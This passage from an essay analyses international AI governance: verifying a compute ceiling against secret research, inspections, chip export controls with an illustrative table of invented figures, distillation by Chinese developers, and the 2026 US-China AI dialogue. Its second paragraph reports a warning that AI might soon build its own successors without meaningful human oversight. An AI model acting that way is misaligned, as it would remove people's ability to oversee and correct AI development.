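*Research would continue in secret.* A team improving training methods needs far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model. To detect such research, the MIRI draft proposes interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so if a secret programme hired them, their absence from other jobs would be noticeable.

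That reply is weakening as AI does more of the research. Axios reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Anthropic warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. A government with such a model would need fewer scientists, so inspectors would have fewer people to interview.

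Plan A relies more on openness. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports publishing AI research so that people can learn which work is dangerous and stop doing it. But a covert programme could use the same papers. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that the plan does nothing to slow the research. The objection is strong if progress in methods is near the top of Barnett's range, because publication would then help reduce the number of chips a cheat needs.

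*Inspections would expose secrets.* Vaynman and Volpe put AI in their dead zone for this reason. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but argue that racing is more dangerous. They prefer chips that report whether they are being used for something forbidden without revealing the rest of their work. Such chips would help with commercial data centres, but less with a secret military site, where even the number and location of the chips may be valuable to an enemy. As a last resort, Barnett proposes switching chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it, which protects the data but loses the chips' economic benefit.

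Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the common criticism of Plan A that tracking chips would require mass surveillance. The argument is persuasive as long as dangerous training needs buildings full of chips, because the rules then apply to data centres and not private homes. It would be less persuasive if better methods made such training possible in a single office.

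*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A as only half of a deal because it explains how to make computing visible but has no procedures for making decisions. For example, American officials might think a new model is safe while Chinese officials don't. If the ceiling stays in place, the side that expects to benefit more from the model has a reason to leave. If the ceiling rises, the more cautious side has gained little from the agreement. The two countries could therefore resume competing through disputes over the ceiling, even while complying with every inspection.

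### What export controls have done

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. These controls restrict a rival, so China's response to them can't show how it would respond if the United States restricted its own AI development.

Chip export controls can slow China's AI while stimulating its chip industry. The invented figures below illustrate how much computing power Chinese companies might add in a year.

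| | From imported chips | From Chinese chips | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No controls | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Controls without stimulation | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Controls with stimulation | 30 | 40 | 70 |

In this example, the controls double Chinese chip output from 20 units to 40 but still leave the country with 30 percent less computing power. The controls would increase China's total computing power only if Chinese production rose above 70 units. The 20 extra units count as stimulation, whereas Huawei selling its existing output to customers who had wanted Nvidia's chips would be market displacement.

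There is reasonable evidence that chip restrictions have slowed China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, as Lawder and Chiacu reported. Neither man is neutral, since Liang wanted chips and Bessent was defending the policy.

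The evidence that the October 2022 controls stimulated China's chip effort is mixed, because the effort is much older than the controls. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The amount rose 47 percent from the first round to the second and 69 percent from the second to the third, which is consistent with some stimulation. But each new generation of factories also costs more, and American sanctions on Huawei had already begun in 2019. In July 2022, three months before the controls, analysts found a 7-nanometre chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The controls can't have caused that advance, though fear of them might have contributed.

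Chinese companies have also ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they are allowed to buy with a licence. Bessent said this was because China is trying to build its own chips. If he is right, some of the effect may outlast the restriction, because a country that has been cut off once has reason not to depend on the same supplier again. Washington tightened the rules on 16 November, including those for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

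An agreement that gave both countries the same limit would reduce this motive for self-sufficiency but not eliminate it, since each would still want chips in case the agreement collapsed.

### Copying the leader's models

China's AI models trail by months, even though its chips trail by years. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek tested this with its own models in the 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*. A mid-sized model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a mathematics contest and cost less to train than a model of the same size that learned through large-scale trial and error, which solved 47 percent.

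That experiment compares two ways of training a small model, so it doesn't measure how much distillation has narrowed the gap between China and the American frontier. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, whereas two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", according to Willison (2026). His company sells the kind of model that others copy, so it would benefit commercially from one.

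Distillation shortens the follower's usual lag but makes the follower dependent on the leader's progress. By Gan's formula, a follower that is six months behind and gets half of its progress from copying needs about 8.3 months to catch up once the leader stops. Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months applies only to a follower that copies nothing. If copying is as important as American officials say, displacement would take more than six months from the start of a unilateral pause, and Chinese progress would slow in the meantime.

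### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, along with a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due in November.

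Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither country had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

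US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China would exchange methods of testing AI models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow development. Shared tests could still help a later agreement, because two governments can't enforce a limit on capability until they measure capability the same way.

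Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Ng reported that the two countries' disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

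It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Bessent returned with an understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but he described no limit on training, no inspections and no agreed definition of an incident. He also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments have so far agreed to talk about the danger while competing as before, which puts neither at a disadvantage.

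### What would count for or against Vinge

No leading country has stopped developing frontier AI, so nobody has been able to observe displacement. A unilateral American pause would allow a fairly clear test if forecasters recorded their predictions first. For example, they might predict that China, working at its planned pace, would overtake the paused American systems after 12 months.

| What China does after the pause | What it suggests |
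| --- | --- |
| Overtakes after about 12 months | Displacement |
| Overtakes after 7 months, with much more spending than it had planned | Displacement and stimulation |
| Overtakes after 20 months | Displacement, but a longer delay because there was less to copy |
| Accepts the same limit and admits inspectors | A trust dilemma |

The first three outcomes would support Vinge's warning that forbidding automation only ensures someone else gets it first, while the last would count against it. A delay of 20 months might still be worth having.

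His stronger claim is that progress would continue even if every government was afraid. That claim would gain support if both governments came to consider the danger extreme, had inspections that protected their secrets, and still refused a limit or cheated on one. Trump's opposition to global rules doesn't support it, because he thinks regulation is the greater danger and so isn't deeply afraid of the technology.

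Evidence against the claim that competitive pressure makes bans ineffective would have to show countries giving up something valuable to comply. For example, both countries might leave finished data centres idle, or hold back a model that each knew would make money, and let the other's inspectors confirm it. A few years without a detected violation would prove little, because the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for much longer. The evidence would be more convincing if inspectors had also found chips that a government deliberately hid from them in a trial.
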